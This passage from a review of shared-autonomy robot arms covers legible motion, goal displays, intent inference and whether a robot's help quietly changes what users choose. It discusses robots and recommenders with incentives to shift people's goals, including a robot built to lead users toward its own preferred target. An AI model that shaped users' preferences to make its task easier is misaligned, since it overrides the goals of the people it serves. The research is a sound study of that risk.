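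This offers a second explanation for the lower effort in Liu and colleagues' studies. People may have let go because they saw that the robot had understood them, or they may have copied its exaggerated motion and so given it clearer evidence with fewer pushes. Recording the direction of the pushes as well as their strength would help distinguish these explanations. With both methods, as the ninth participant's case warns, a user who doesn't know why the arm is swinging wide may think the motion is a mistake.

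### Showing the goal or the whole path

Liu and colleagues chose motion partly because displays need extra hardware and divide the user's attention. But a display can show things that a few centimetres of motion can't. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020), 27 people used a robot arm to grasp four objects while wearing an augmented-reality headset. One group saw no information about the robot's plans. Another saw a sphere around an object whenever its estimated probability of being the user's goal passed 50%. The third group saw the sphere and also images of the gripper at points along the robot's planned path. Everyone used three levels of assistance, in which the robot's share of control was 25%, 50% or 99%.

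| What the headset showed | Part of the path with no user input | Predictability (1 to 5) | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 2.22 | 63 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.26 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.15 | 77 |

People who were shown the robot's goal and path left the controls alone for significantly longer, and found the robot significantly more predictable, than people who were shown nothing. Showing the goal alone did not significantly increase either measure, but with about nine people per group, a small benefit could easily go unnoticed. The differences in usability were not significant.

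Brooks and Szafir attribute this to people's need to know how the robot will reach the object as well as which object it will reach for. An arm may first move away from its target because of a joint limit, which looks like a mistake even to someone who can see that the right object is marked. This is a problem for legible motion, which shows the goal by taking a less expected path. Showing that path in advance might reassure the user, but none of these studies combined legible motion with a preview of the path.

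Belsare and colleagues, by contrast, found that marking the inferred object on a screen was enough to improve agreement about the goal. The two results are compatible because they concern different behavior. A person who sees the wrong object marked can immediately steer more clearly, even if they don't trust the robot enough to let go when the right one is marked.

Participants in Belsare and colleagues' study wanted different amounts of detail in different tasks. When putting groceries on shelves, 52% preferred to see every candidate with its probability, and 24% preferred a single box around the inferred object. When sorting recycling from a cluttered table, only 16% preferred the probabilities, and 48% preferred the single box. In the sorting task, the single box was also the only display that significantly raised trust, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Hardly anyone liked hearing the probabilities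 read aloud, and one person found it so distracting that they couldn't concentrate on the task.

What a display should show also depends on how the robot uses its belief. If the robot helps the user toward the most likely goal, a box around that object describes the help correctly. Aronson and Short show that hindsight optimization, in open space, instead draws the arm toward the average position of the goals, weighted by the robot's belief. The user's input therefore moves an invisible target that may lie between two objects. They compare this to driving a car and controlling its speed only through cruise control. A box around one object would mislead the user about where the assistance is pulling the arm.

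### Reading input from someone who can see the belief

People's input means something different when they can see the robot's belief about their goal. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) measured this change in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* and then adjusted the user model to fit it.

Hoegerman and colleagues first had 25 people watch the start of an animated arm's motion online and choose whether to steer it or let it continue. Ten others steered a real arm. Both groups worked with and without a display of the probability the robot assigned to each of three objects being the goal. With the display, the online participants let the arm continue significantly more often, and those steering the real arm gave significantly less input. Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people let go when the robot is right and intervene when it is wrong. Their results support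 the claim about letting go more directly, because both measures show people steering less.

In the adjusted user model, the cost of an input for goal g is

(change in distance to g) + b(g) × (size of the input)

The factor b(g) lets effort affect the belief by making the penalty on effort differ between goals. The penalty is largest for the goal that the display shows as most likely, because a person who wants that goal has little reason to keep pushing. Any push therefore counts as evidence against that goal.

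Suppose the display in the table scene gives the cup a probability of 74%, and the user pushes forward. The ordinary model leaves that probability unchanged, since a forward push suits both objects. With β = 3 and a push of size 1, the adjusted model lowers it to 40%. This is a good inference if the user is pushing because they disagree with the display, but a bad one if they want the cup and are helping the arm move toward it, as people do when they are impatient or used to steering.

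Hoegerman and colleagues use a simplified Boltzmann model in which the robot's belief about the user's goal doesn't change when the user lets go of the stick. Instead, the robot's share of control rises step by step for as long as the user leaves the stick alone. In the full model, letting go would count as evidence for the displayed goal.

Twelve people then used three systems for kitchen tasks such as bringing a salt or pepper shaker to a plate. One had no display, one had the display with the ordinary model, and one had the display with the new method. The new method needed significantly fewer inputs in all three tasks, and participants rated it higher for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. Because the new method combines the adjusted user model with the rule for raising the robot's share of control, the study can't show how much each contributed.

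### Getting the attention of someone who is looking away

A legible motion or a marked object doesn't help someone who isn't watching. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) combined a headset with a wristband that squeezes and vibrates when the robot needs guidance. They distinguish the robot's intent, the goal it is heading for, from its inference, which also includes the alternative goals and how likely they are. The headset draws a path to each possible goal, bright orange if the goal is likely and transparent if the robot has ruled it out.

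To decide when to use the wristband, the robot calculates

Σ b(g) × (value of the best movement for g − value of the robot's own movement for g)

The wristband alerts the user when the robot's expected loss from acting on its current belief passes a threshold. On the way to a set of shelves, the paths to the upper and lower shelf are nearly the same, so the loss is small and the wristband stays still. Near the shelves, the paths separate and the loss grows. Unlike a threshold on entropy, this rule accounts for how bad a mistake would be. The robot then uses mutual information to choose the most useful direction for the user's next input. The band vibrates at the top and bottom to prompt a push up or down, or on both sides to prompt a push left or right.

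Ten people did four tasks with each of four kinds of feedback while playing a tracking game on a screen placed so that they couldn't watch it and the robot at once.

| Feedback | Result |
|---|---|
| Computer screen with probabilities and text alerts | Baseline |
| Headset only | No significant difference in steering time from the screen |
| Wristband only | Higher game scores than with the screen or headset |
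| Headset and wristband | Least steering time, with game scores about as high as with the wristband alone |

The combination also had the highest teaching efficiency, defined as the robot's final belief in the right goal divided by the time spent steering. Less steering time raises this number automatically, so the two results are not independent. Several participants found the headset uncomfortable, and Mullen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary screen with the wristband might work about as well.

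A robot can also signal its intent through the controls the user is already holding. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* describes a guidance field that conveys this intent while the person steers. Seven participants preferred using it with a force-feedback device because they could feel the guidance, and five preferred a joystick, which was simpler and familiar from games.

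### Body motion compared with lights and words

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared motion with other signals on one robot. In an online study, 210 people watched short videos of a four-legged robot near pedestrians and chose from six answers to say what it would do next. The robot signaled with motion (leaning, crouching or moving a limb), lights, speech or text on a display.

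| Signal | Correct answers | 
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body motion | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than chance. With body motion, they were right about three times as often but slightly less confident (4.2 against 4.7 out of 7). Adding a second signal that agreed with the first did not make people more accurate than speech or text alone.

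Text and speech had an advantage in this test because a phrase such as "TURNING LEFT" nearly matches one of the possible answers. The researchers also hadn't optimized the body motions for legibility. The robot was signaling its own next action to strangers, who had to pick it out of six possibilities. Someone steering an arm already has a goal in mind and only needs to recognize whether the robot has inferred it, which is partly why motion alone could bring Liu and colleagues' participants to 96%.

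A robot arm could instead say "tissue box" and take the direct path, avoiding the extra 1.2 seconds that legible motion took in Liu and colleagues' study. Speech works best when the robot's belief about the goal is stable. If the belief keeps changing, the user hears a string of object names while trying to steer. The arm's direction also changes with the belief, but the user can check it whenever they look.

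## Where eliciting a goal becomes shaping it

A robot can say "tissue box" without moving its arm. If it instead swings the arm to the right to show that it has inferred the tissue box, it also moves the arm away from the cup. A user who wanted the cup then has further to go and may settle for the tissues. The same thing can happen when the robot moves its arm to find out the user's goal.

### Three effects of one action

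A robot's action can change the user's next input, the robot's belief about what the user wants, and the goal the user ends up pursuing. When the robot switches the joystick to the sideways mode, a user who wants the tissue box pushes right instead of forward, and the robot's belief that the user wants the tissue box rises from 50% to 74%. Intent disambiguation should work as it does here, changing the input and the belief while the user still wants the tissues.

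Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) call this effect on the input "influencing" in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. Their planner steers people toward critical decision points, situations where people with different goals would do different things next. It finds them by adding up how much the predicted next actions differ between every pair of goals.

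Effects on the goal itself need another formula. Jain and Argall's transition term gives the probability p(g′ | g) of a change from goal g to goal g′, whatever the robot does. To represent the robot's effect on the goal, this probability has to depend on the robot's action a, or on the situation s′ that the action creates:

p(g′ | g, s′, a)

The robot is shaping the user's goal if the probabilities depend on its action; otherwise it can only elicit the goal. The dependence can be direct, as when the robot suggests a drink and the user likes the idea, or it can come from the situation the action creates, as when the arm's position makes one object nearer than the other.

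Gopinath and colleagues leave out both a and s′, assuming that the user's current goal depends only on the previous one. They simplify further by assuming that the goal never changes. Their model therefore rules out shaping, and the robot can't account for shaping when it decides where to move.

A robot can shape a user's goal in this sense without changing the user's preferences. Someone can still like the cup slightly better but take the tissues because the arm is now closer to the tissues.

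### The argument that disambiguation only elicits

The case for intent disambiguation rests on three premises, which its designers usually leave implicit:

1. The user already has a goal.
2. The robot's action leaves that goal unchanged.
3. The user model still describes how a person with that goal would act in the new situation.

If all three hold, the user's next input is evidence about the goal they had before the robot acted.

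Ghose and colleagues state the first two premises openly. Their robot has a list of candidate goals, and they assume that people don't switch goals partway through. In their main cooking test, a simulated cook followed one of 30 recipes, which required an average of 18.7 steps. Meals took 0.7 extra steps with their planner and 7.0 with a planner that maximizes information gain. Because the simulated cook couldn't switch recipes, the test shows only how well the method works when the premises are true.

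A user who is still deciding among the objects on the table has no goal to reveal. In the sideways mode, they can move only by pushing left or right, and either push leads the robot to assign a 74% probability to one of the objects. Ghose and colleagues' planner puts more pressure on such a user because it prefers actions that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon, which leaves the person fewer steps they can take without committing to a recipe. This gets a cook who has chosen a dish to reveal it sooner, but it also makes an undecided cook choose sooner.

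Arguably, the robot only needs to help with the goal the user has now, even if they formed it a second ago, provided they would have made the same choice from any position and in any mode. If the robot's action swayed the choice, its belief is correct only because it helped to bring about the goal.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes something similar in people's work with language models, where goals form during ordinary work as well as through explicit proposals. Of the requirements that a model added under the user's indirect influence, the largest group (46.7%) came from intentions or preferences the user had not fully specified.

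The case is easier when the user is indifferent, for example between two mugs. The robot makes a mistake only if it stores the choice as a preference and starts the next session with a higher probability for that mug.

Users who change their minds for their own reasons don't pose a problem for the definition, because the probability of a change is then the same whatever the robot does. A transition term lets the robot update its belief about the goal when the user's goal changes. But if that term leaves out the robot's action, the robot treats every change as the user's own. If the arm swings right and the user then steers right, the robot can't tell whether they wanted the object on the right all along, changed their mind for their own reasons, or gave up on the other object because it was now further away.

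Some users go along with the robot because correcting it is too much work. In Liu and colleagues' system, letting go of the joystick barely changes the robot's belief about the user's goal, because a zero input takes no effort and makes no progress toward any goal. But letting go also gives the robot full control, so in practice it has the same effect as agreeing with the robot.

Hoegerman and colleagues expect people to intervene when the robot has inferred the wrong goal. Someone who cares enough probably will, so silence suggests that they have no strong objection. But silence is weaker evidence when objecting is harder, and it is hardest for the people these arms are meant to help.

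A trial with Ghose and colleagues' physical robot shows how a robot could mistake this kind of acceptance for a correct guess. The robot was meant to help make a parfait with nuts and chocolate, but it also fetched strawberries and blueberries. One of the researchers played the partner and had a set recipe to make, but a person making their own breakfast might have added the berries. The robot's list included a parfait with fruit, nuts and chocolate, so its guess would then have become correct.

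### A switch that looks like confirmation

The two objects from the legible-motion example are at (−1, 3) and (1, 3), and the gripper is at (0, 0), so both are 3.16 units away. The user prefers the left object enough to go up to 0.6 units further for it. The robot has wrongly inferred that the user wants the right-hand one, and it starts to move while the user pauses.

| Robot's help | Gripper position | Distance to left object | Distance to right object | Extra distance to left object | User's choice |
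|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 | Left |
| Direct path to the right object | (1/3, 1) | 2.40 | 2.11 | 0.30 | Left |
| Exaggerated path to the right object | (1, 1) | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.83 | Right |
| Straight ahead | (0, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 | Left |

After direct help, the left object is 0.30 units further away than the right one. That is less than 0.6, so the user still chooses the left object. After exaggerated help, the left object is 0.83 units further away, and the user switches to the right one.

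From (1, 1), the right object is straight ahead, so the user pushes forward. With β = 3 and four possible inputs, that push has a 91% probability if the goal is the right object and 49% if it is the left. A robot that gave the right object a 60% probability now gives it 73%. The recorded input looks the same as that of a user who had wanted the right object from the start.

The extra distance that makes the user switch also makes the motion legible. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, the observer compares the robot's progress toward each object. When the two objects start equally distant and equally likely, and the cost is path length, the log-odds in favor of the right-hand object equal the extra distance to the left-hand one. Under this model, the arm can make its goal clearer only by increasing how much farther away the other object is.

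Direct help would also make the user switch if it continued long enough. The switch happens when the extra distance reaches 0.6, after about 53% of the direct path and 32% of the exaggerated one. In both cases, the observer is then 65% sure of the robot's goal. Exaggeration therefore brings the warning and the switch forward by the same amount. People who are better at reading motion than this model assumes would have more warning. If they were three times as sensitive to the extra distance, they would be 86% sure when they switched.

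In this example, the robot's help doesn't change what users with strong preferences choose. Someone with a nosebleed will still go the extra 0.83 units for the tissues. But suppose users' preferences are spread evenly, from 2 units in favor of the object on the left to 2 units in favor of the one on the right. Half of them would choose the object on the right if the arm stayed where it was, 57% would after direct help, and 71% would after exaggerated help. About one user in five would switch because of the exaggerated motion.

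Whether the switch makes the user worse off depends on how much the robot's own travel matters to them. If the user is in a hurry and every unit of travel counts, the trip to the right object takes 3.41 units and ends with an object they like 0.6 units less. This leaves them 0.85 units worse off than if they had gone straight to the left object. If only their own steering counts, they steer 2.00 units instead of 3.16, and this saving outweighs the 0.6 units they lose by getting the other object. They then benefit from the help even though it changed their goal, but neutral help would have been better still. If the robot had travelled the same 1.41 units straight up the middle, the user would have been 1.87 units from the object they preferred.

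### Testing whether the robot can steer what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes agents that learn their goals while already acting. In its main example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent, and accepts the answer.

A child who wants to know which career to pursue can ask either parent. If the parents agree, the child only finds out an answer that already existed, and Armstrong and colleagues call such learning uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the learning is riggable.

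In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the choice of parent doesn't change the average result. Armstrong and colleagues call this unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

The same distinction applies to the arm. Suppose half of all users prefer the left object by 0.6 units and half prefer the right by the same amount. If the arm stays where it is, half of them choose each object. If it always swings to (1, 1), everyone chooses the right object. If it moves to (1, 1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability, half of them again choose each object, but half of all users get the one they liked less. Counting only how often people chose each object wouldn't reveal this effect.

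The robot's own calculations wouldn't reveal the problem either, because under Bayes' rule the average of its predicted future beliefs always equals its current belief. But if the robot's motion changes people's goals, its belief in the goal it moved toward will tend to rise. Designers could look for this drift in recorded data, but a poor user model can also cause it. To tell the two causes apart, they would have to choose some of the robot's moves at random and compare what people did next.

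### Are contextual nudges nudges?

Gopinath and colleagues call their robot's moves contextual nudges. They describe nudging as influencing a choice "without limiting the choice set or making other alternatives more costly". The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*. In *Rethinking nudge*, Mongin and Cozic (2018) find several definitions in the book that don't imply one another. By one definition, a nudge forbids no option and doesn't significantly change people's economic incentives. By another, it changes the behavior of ordinary people but would have no effect on perfectly rational ones, whom Thaler and Sunstein call Econs.

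A move to (1, 1) forbids nothing, since the user can still steer to the left object. Whether it changes economic incentives depends on how broadly one reads "economic". If the word covers only prices and incomes, the move leaves incentives alone, but so would electroshock therapy, an example Mongin and Cozic take from earlier critics. Thaler and Sunstein say in a footnote that a nudge may impose cognitive costs, but "only if any costs are low". In the example, the extra 0.83 units are about a quarter of the original distance and enough to outweigh the user's preference, which isn't a low cost for someone who steers by sip-and-puff.

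Mode switches can fail the same test. If a robot moves the seven-mode head array forward by one mode, the user needs six presses to get back to the mode they were in.

The move doesn't fit the definition based on Econs either. A perfectly rational user would take the new distances into account, so the switch is an ordinary response to them. Thaler and Sunstein also expect a nudge to be easy to avoid, but users in Gopinath and colleagues' study couldn't interrupt the robot's turn.

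The robot could only move within a small block of grid squares, so each move added little to the distance. But several moves in the same direction could add up, and the distance term in the robot's score encourages this. When there are two goals and the robot already considers one more likely, the term draws it toward that goal.

The user model also assumes, somewhat inconsistently, that people try to keep distance and mode switches low on the way to their goal, but that neither affects which goal they pursue. This second assumption is reasonable when an experimenter assigns the goal, as in this study, but less so when someone is choosing between a drink and a snack.

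Ordinary nudges also have a different purpose. A cafeteria puts fruit at eye level so that more people will choose it. Intent disambiguation works only if the robot's move changes the user's input without changing what they choose.

### Ways to avoid shaping, and what they cost

One approach is to penalize the robot for influencing what the user wants. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this for programs that choose what to show people online. They first predict how a recommender would change users' preferences. They then compare how much users would value their chosen items under the new preferences and under "safe" ones. The safe preferences can be users' initial preferences or an estimate of how their preferences would have developed without the recommender.

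In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on this measure than one that considered only the next choice, which in turn scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method also penalizes harmless changes that aren't on the list of safe ones.

A designer could penalize the arm for every unit by which it increases the gap between its distances to the goals. This need not interfere much with disambiguation. At (0, 2), both objects are 1.41 units away, at 45 degrees to either side. With β = 3, a user in the sideways mode pushes toward their goal 99% of the time there, compared with 87% at the start. The robot learns more while staying equally far from both objects, and the whole trip is 3.41 units long, the same as the exaggerated path.

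Legible assistance can't avoid the penalty so easily, because the gap makes the motion legible. The penalty would apply even when the robot has inferred the right goal, since it can't reach any object without moving away from others. A spoken name or a box on a screen shows the inferred goal without changing any distances, although it might still suggest that goal to the user.

Another approach is to keep the user's options open without inferring a goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) has the robot increase the person's empowerment, the largest amount of information that the person's sequence of actions could carry about the situation they end up in. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach.

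The first test used a grid where a robot could move the heavy blocks that trapped a simulated person. The results below are for a person trapped in the center by four blocks.

| Robot's method | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, short list that includes the goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, short list that omits the goal | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square on the list | 50% | 2.27 |
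| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block and gave the robot no further evidence. The empowerment method avoided this, but successful trips took longer.

Du and colleagues had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with two learned assistants, one of which received an extra reward for empowerment. People landed successfully 33% of the time with that assistant and 17% with the other. Empowerment takes too long to compute during live control, so the reward used a rough substitute, the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random simulated runs. Some participants said the extra stability came with less control over the side thrusters. Neither assistant had a list of goals, so the study doesn't show how empowerment compares with explicit goal inference for real users.

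Empowerment wouldn't necessarily prevent the switch in the two-object example. Suppose it depends only on how many of the two objects are within a given distance of the gripper. With a limit of 2.5 units, the gripper can reach both objects from (1/3, 1), which gives 1 bit, but only the right one from (1, 1), which gives 0 bits. A robot that preserves empowerment would therefore reject the exaggerated move. With a limit of 3 units, the gripper can reach both objects from either position, so the robot would have no reason to avoid the move that makes the user switch.

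*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, increasing a person's empowerment over a long enough horizon guarantees them a minimum reward, averaged over the goals they might have. A particular user can still do badly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds that assisting one person can reduce the empowerment of someone else nearby. At a shared table, an arm that keeps every object within its user's reach may move some of them out of other people's reach.

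A third approach is for the robot to ask the user which object they want before it moves. At (0, 0), both objects are equally far away, so the user in the example would name the left one. The robot's motion couldn't have affected that answer. If the user later steered toward the right object, the robot could check whether they had changed their mind.

A question from the robot interrupts the user and makes an undecided user choose earlier than they otherwise would. The robot must also treat the answer as open to revision, or it will hold users to goals they no longer have.

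### When the robot can influence what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a more general model. They describe a person by a variable θ, which covers everything that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In the model, the robot's action can change θ as well as the state of the world s:

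T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

They define influence by comparing the robot's behavior with a policy of doing nothing. The robot influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have under that policy. It has an incentive to influence the person if every policy that is optimal for its objective does so.

Gopinath and colleagues' score contains no reward for changing the user's goal, so any shaping is a side effect. A robot that learns from completed trips could be rewarded for shaping. If the object on the right is easier to grasp, and each trip counts as a success whenever the user gets the object they finally steered toward, the robot can succeed more often by swinging right early and influencing the user's choice.

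Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. Five of them would apply to the arm as follows.

| Objective | What counts for the arm | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The goal the user has at the end | The robot can succeed by changing the goal |
| Real-time reward | The goal the user has at each step | An early change can pay off over the remaining steps |
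| Initial reward | The goal the user had at the start | The robot works against users who change their minds |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current goal, but goals must develop as they would without the robot | Few helpful actions may remain |
| ParetoUD | Every goal the user might come to have, none of which may do worse than with no help | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Limiting how far ahead the robot plans rules out influence that takes many steps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues show that even a system that plans only one step ahead can have an incentive to influence people. For example, a recommender can gain clicks from misleading headlines and lose users' trust later. Disambiguation methods that look only one input ahead can also shape goals by accident.

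The model doesn't determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues show that people can react differently to two situations with the same mathematical structure once they learn the context. An arm that swings toward a glass of water might please a user who had asked for reminders to drink and annoy one who hadn't. The model also can't directly represent a preference about being influenced, such as the first user's request.

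Whether the robot influenced the user in the two-object example depends on what θ includes. The user's preference for the left object stays at 0.6 units throughout. If θ is only that preference, the robot moved the gripper without influencing the user. If θ includes the object the user is currently trying to reach, the robot did influence them. The definition of shaping used here includes that object in θ, because an assistive arm has to help with the object the user is reaching for.

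Doing nothing is also hard to define for an arm. A robot that stops helping still leaves the gripper in some position and the joystick in some mode, and both make some objects easier to reach than others. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that any design expands some actions and constrains others, and so affects what people come to want. A designer could use the gripper's position when the user last had full control as the baseline, but if the arm had already moved it to the right by then, the baseline would favor the object on the right.

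## Experiments on robots that change what people choose

If an experimenter tells people to fetch the tissues rather than the cup, the study can show how soon the robot infers that goal and how much steering it saves them, but it can't show whether the same help would have changed what people chose for themselves, because taking the cup would count as failing the task.

In the main studies of intent disambiguation and legible assistance, people generally didn't choose their own goals. Gopinath and Argall assigned the targets, as did Gopinath and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also assigned them in their trials with a real arm, but don't report how people got their targets in the on-screen study. In Dragan and Srinivasa's video studies, the robot had its own goal, so viewers had no goal to choose. There are good reasons to fix the goals. For example, Belsare and colleagues defined the possible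 targets and the structure of each task in advance, so they could compute their measures automatically from the logs.

Javdani and colleagues' feeding study came closer to giving people a free choice. According to Javdani's thesis, people said aloud which of three bites they wanted before they steered the arm, and a trial succeeded only if they got that bite. A trial therefore failed if the arm drew someone to a different bite. Trials succeeded significantly more often with hindsight optimization than with the method that predicts one goal, so the arm probably didn't divert many people. But Javdani doesn't separate changes of mind from bites that people missed with the fork, and people may feel they should stick to a bite they have just named.

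### A robot that tries to change the goal

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot to influence which goal the user chooses. They note that users can choose badly, for example by picking a grasp that will slip. The robot assumes that it knows the better goal. It guides users towards that goal if they seem willing to follow, and goes along with their choice if they don't.

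The model describes each user by their adaptability, the probability that they adopt the goal they think the robot is pursuing. At each step,

probability of switching = adaptability × probability the user assigns to the robot heading for the other goal

This is a transition term that depends on the robot's action, and it also makes clear motion more persuasive in the model. With an adaptability of 0.75, a user who can't tell which of two goals the robot is heading for has a 38% chance of switching. A user who is 95% sure that it is heading for the other goal has a 71% chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues didn't vary the clarity of the motion, so this effect is an assumption of the model, though a worrying one for legible assistance.

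The robot estimates how adaptable a user is from whether they follow it. In the experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of obvious disagreement subtracted 0.32 points. Four such steps would lose more than the one point gained by reaching the better goal, so the robot had little reason to keep opposing a user who wouldn't adapt. In simulation, some users who never adapted still ended up at the robot's goal. They had started by pushing straight ahead, and by the time the robot recognized that they wouldn't follow, the arm was so close to the robot's goal that it continued there.

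In the experiment, 51 participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm in clearing two bottles from a table. Each participant chose which bottle the arm should take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the robot's better goal. One group worked with the robot described above, a second with a robot that followed the user's preference, and a third with a robot that always went to its better goal.

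With the robot that tried to lead them, 12 of 16 people steered to its bottle in at least one of three trials, and 9 did so in the last trial. Only 2 of 17 people ever changed their choice with the robot that followed them. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and only one of the people who changed gave a reason unrelated to the robot.

The study shows that a robot arm can change people's choices, at least when little depends on them. Participants were only choosing which of two bottles to clear first. The experimenters had also told both of these groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, which may have made people quicker to give in. The experimenters did not measure whether participants regretted giving in.

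People rated their trust in the robot that led them at an average of 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than for the robot that ignored them and not significantly lower than for the one that followed them. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate loss of trust, but a good trust score doesn't show that a robot has left its users' goals alone.

### Help that arrives before the choice

A robot designed only to help might also change a person's choice by moving before they have made it. Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*. Participants chose from three bins of unfamiliar candy and could keep the piece they picked. For five seconds, an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The robot then moved toward the bin that their gaze suggested they liked most, moved toward the one they seemed to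 like least, or stayed still. The selection buttons lit up only after this.

When the robot moved toward the predicted favorite, 42% of people took it, compared with 33% in the group where the robot stayed still. The difference wasn't significant, but with 33 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points fewer people taking the favorite to 32 points more. In the earlier example with two objects, the exaggerated motion made about one user in five switch. An effect of that size would fit these data about as well as no effect.

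The predictions were also weak. Predictions from gaze matched the chosen bin 44% of the time in the earlier trials without robot motion, and were no better than chance in the group where the robot stayed still in the final trial. The robot must often have moved toward a candy the person didn't particularly want, even when it was supposed to move toward the one they preferred.

Some participants' comments suggest that the robot's motion did affect their choices. One felt that the robot "wanted" them to choose the middle bin and said this was why they didn't take the one they had originally wanted. Another saw the arm move to the candy they had in mind and considered taking a different one, but kept to their choice because it would make the robot's job easier. If some people follow the robot's suggestion and others avoid it, the two effects can cancel out in the average.

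A few people had reasons unrelated to taste, such as wanting to see whether the arm could reach every bin. Newman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which robots' movements changed the intentions of 68% of 15 people in a room. The influence weakened as people became familiar with the robots, so a single session with a new robot may overstate the effect at home.

### Feeling in control

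Users would benefit from being able to feel when a robot is shaping their choices. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) studied the feeling that one's own actions control what happens. They had 24 people grasp a can with a robot arm and varied the robot's share of control from 0% to 100%. As the robot's share rose, people felt less in control and the arm took shorter paths.

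People felt less in control even though each trial had only one goal, which the robot knew, so it could not lead them to another. A robot can also change a user's goal while their measured sense of agency rises. Collier and colleagues suggest monitoring the sense of agency through the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual motion. In the table scene, a user who pushes forward while legible assistance pulls to the right might see the arm move 20 degrees away from their command. If they give up on the cup and push the way the robot is already going, the angle falls to zero. The measure would then suggest that the user had regained control, when they had actually given up their goal.

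In the second part of the study, participants set the robot's share with a dial that started at 50%. In 54% of the 192 trials the average setting stayed at or near 50%, and in two-thirds of them nobody adjusted the dial during the trial. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have biased how much help people used. Only a study that varied the starting position could confirm this.

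The sense of agency also depends on who decided what the robot does. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked people to rate robots with four levels of autonomy for household tasks. A robot that users had programmed themselves preserved their sense of agency well, even though it acted autonomously. People may therefore still feel in control when a robot helps them a lot, provided that they chose the goal themselves.

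### How help changes the user's input

Even when the goal stays the same, people steer differently once a robot helps them. Javdani found very different reactions in the grasping study. One participant, who preferred hindsight optimization, never steered along one of the three axes when using that method, because the robot always controlled that axis. Another pushed against the help, even when the robot was moving just as it would have if it had known the goal.

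Both reactions can mislead a robot whose user model assumes people steer without help. The first person's inputs give no evidence about the goal's position along the axis they left to the robot. The second person's inputs can count as evidence against the goal they want. In the table scene, if a user who wants the tissues pushes left to slow an arm that is swinging right too fast, the robot would multiply the odds in favor of the cup by 2.8.

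People also adapt deliberately to a robot's help. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) had 24 people move a ball around a screen to pop bubbles, with three levels of help. Without help, people described using tricks such as moving along diagonals. When the robot had half the control, many steered toward a cluster of bubbles and left the details to the robot. The robot's inference was based on the assumption that each user was after one particular bubble, which describes that strategy poorly. The bubbles were all worth the same, so nobody lost anything by aiming at different ones.

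In Aronson and Short's second study, people used a robot to pick up a cup while its assistance pulled toward the wrong goals, and they managed to overcome it. This suggests that people with a definite goal can learn to compensate for bad help, though someone with a mild preference might not bother.

Javdani's remedy is to learn a second user model from assisted trials. This model stays as close as possible to the model of unassisted steering while matching how people react to recent help, including how often they oppose it. The robot uses the new model to simulate a few steps ahead and avoid help that the user would probably resist. Javdani tested this online with 55 people who steered through a grid. The robot could help only by switching control modes.

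| Help | Average cost to the user | How often user and robot switched modes at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | Not applicable |
| Model of unassisted steering | 18.8 | 5.7% |
| Model learned from assisted steering | 18.1 | 3.3% |

Simultaneous switches raise the cost because they cancel out. The learned model made them significantly rarer but reduced the cost by only about 4%. The screen displayed each person's goal, so people couldn't have avoided these clashes by settling for a different goal. If people had chosen their own goals, fewer clashes could also mean that more of them had given up on the goal they wanted.

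### An experiment that could separate eliciting from shaping

A suitable experiment would record what people want, leave them free to choose, and vary the robot's help at random. Participants could rate 20 snacks and drinks a week before the session. The researchers would then place two of these items, with either similar or very different ratings, within reach of the robot arm. Participants would keep whichever item they took, and the researchers would not ask them to name a choice first.

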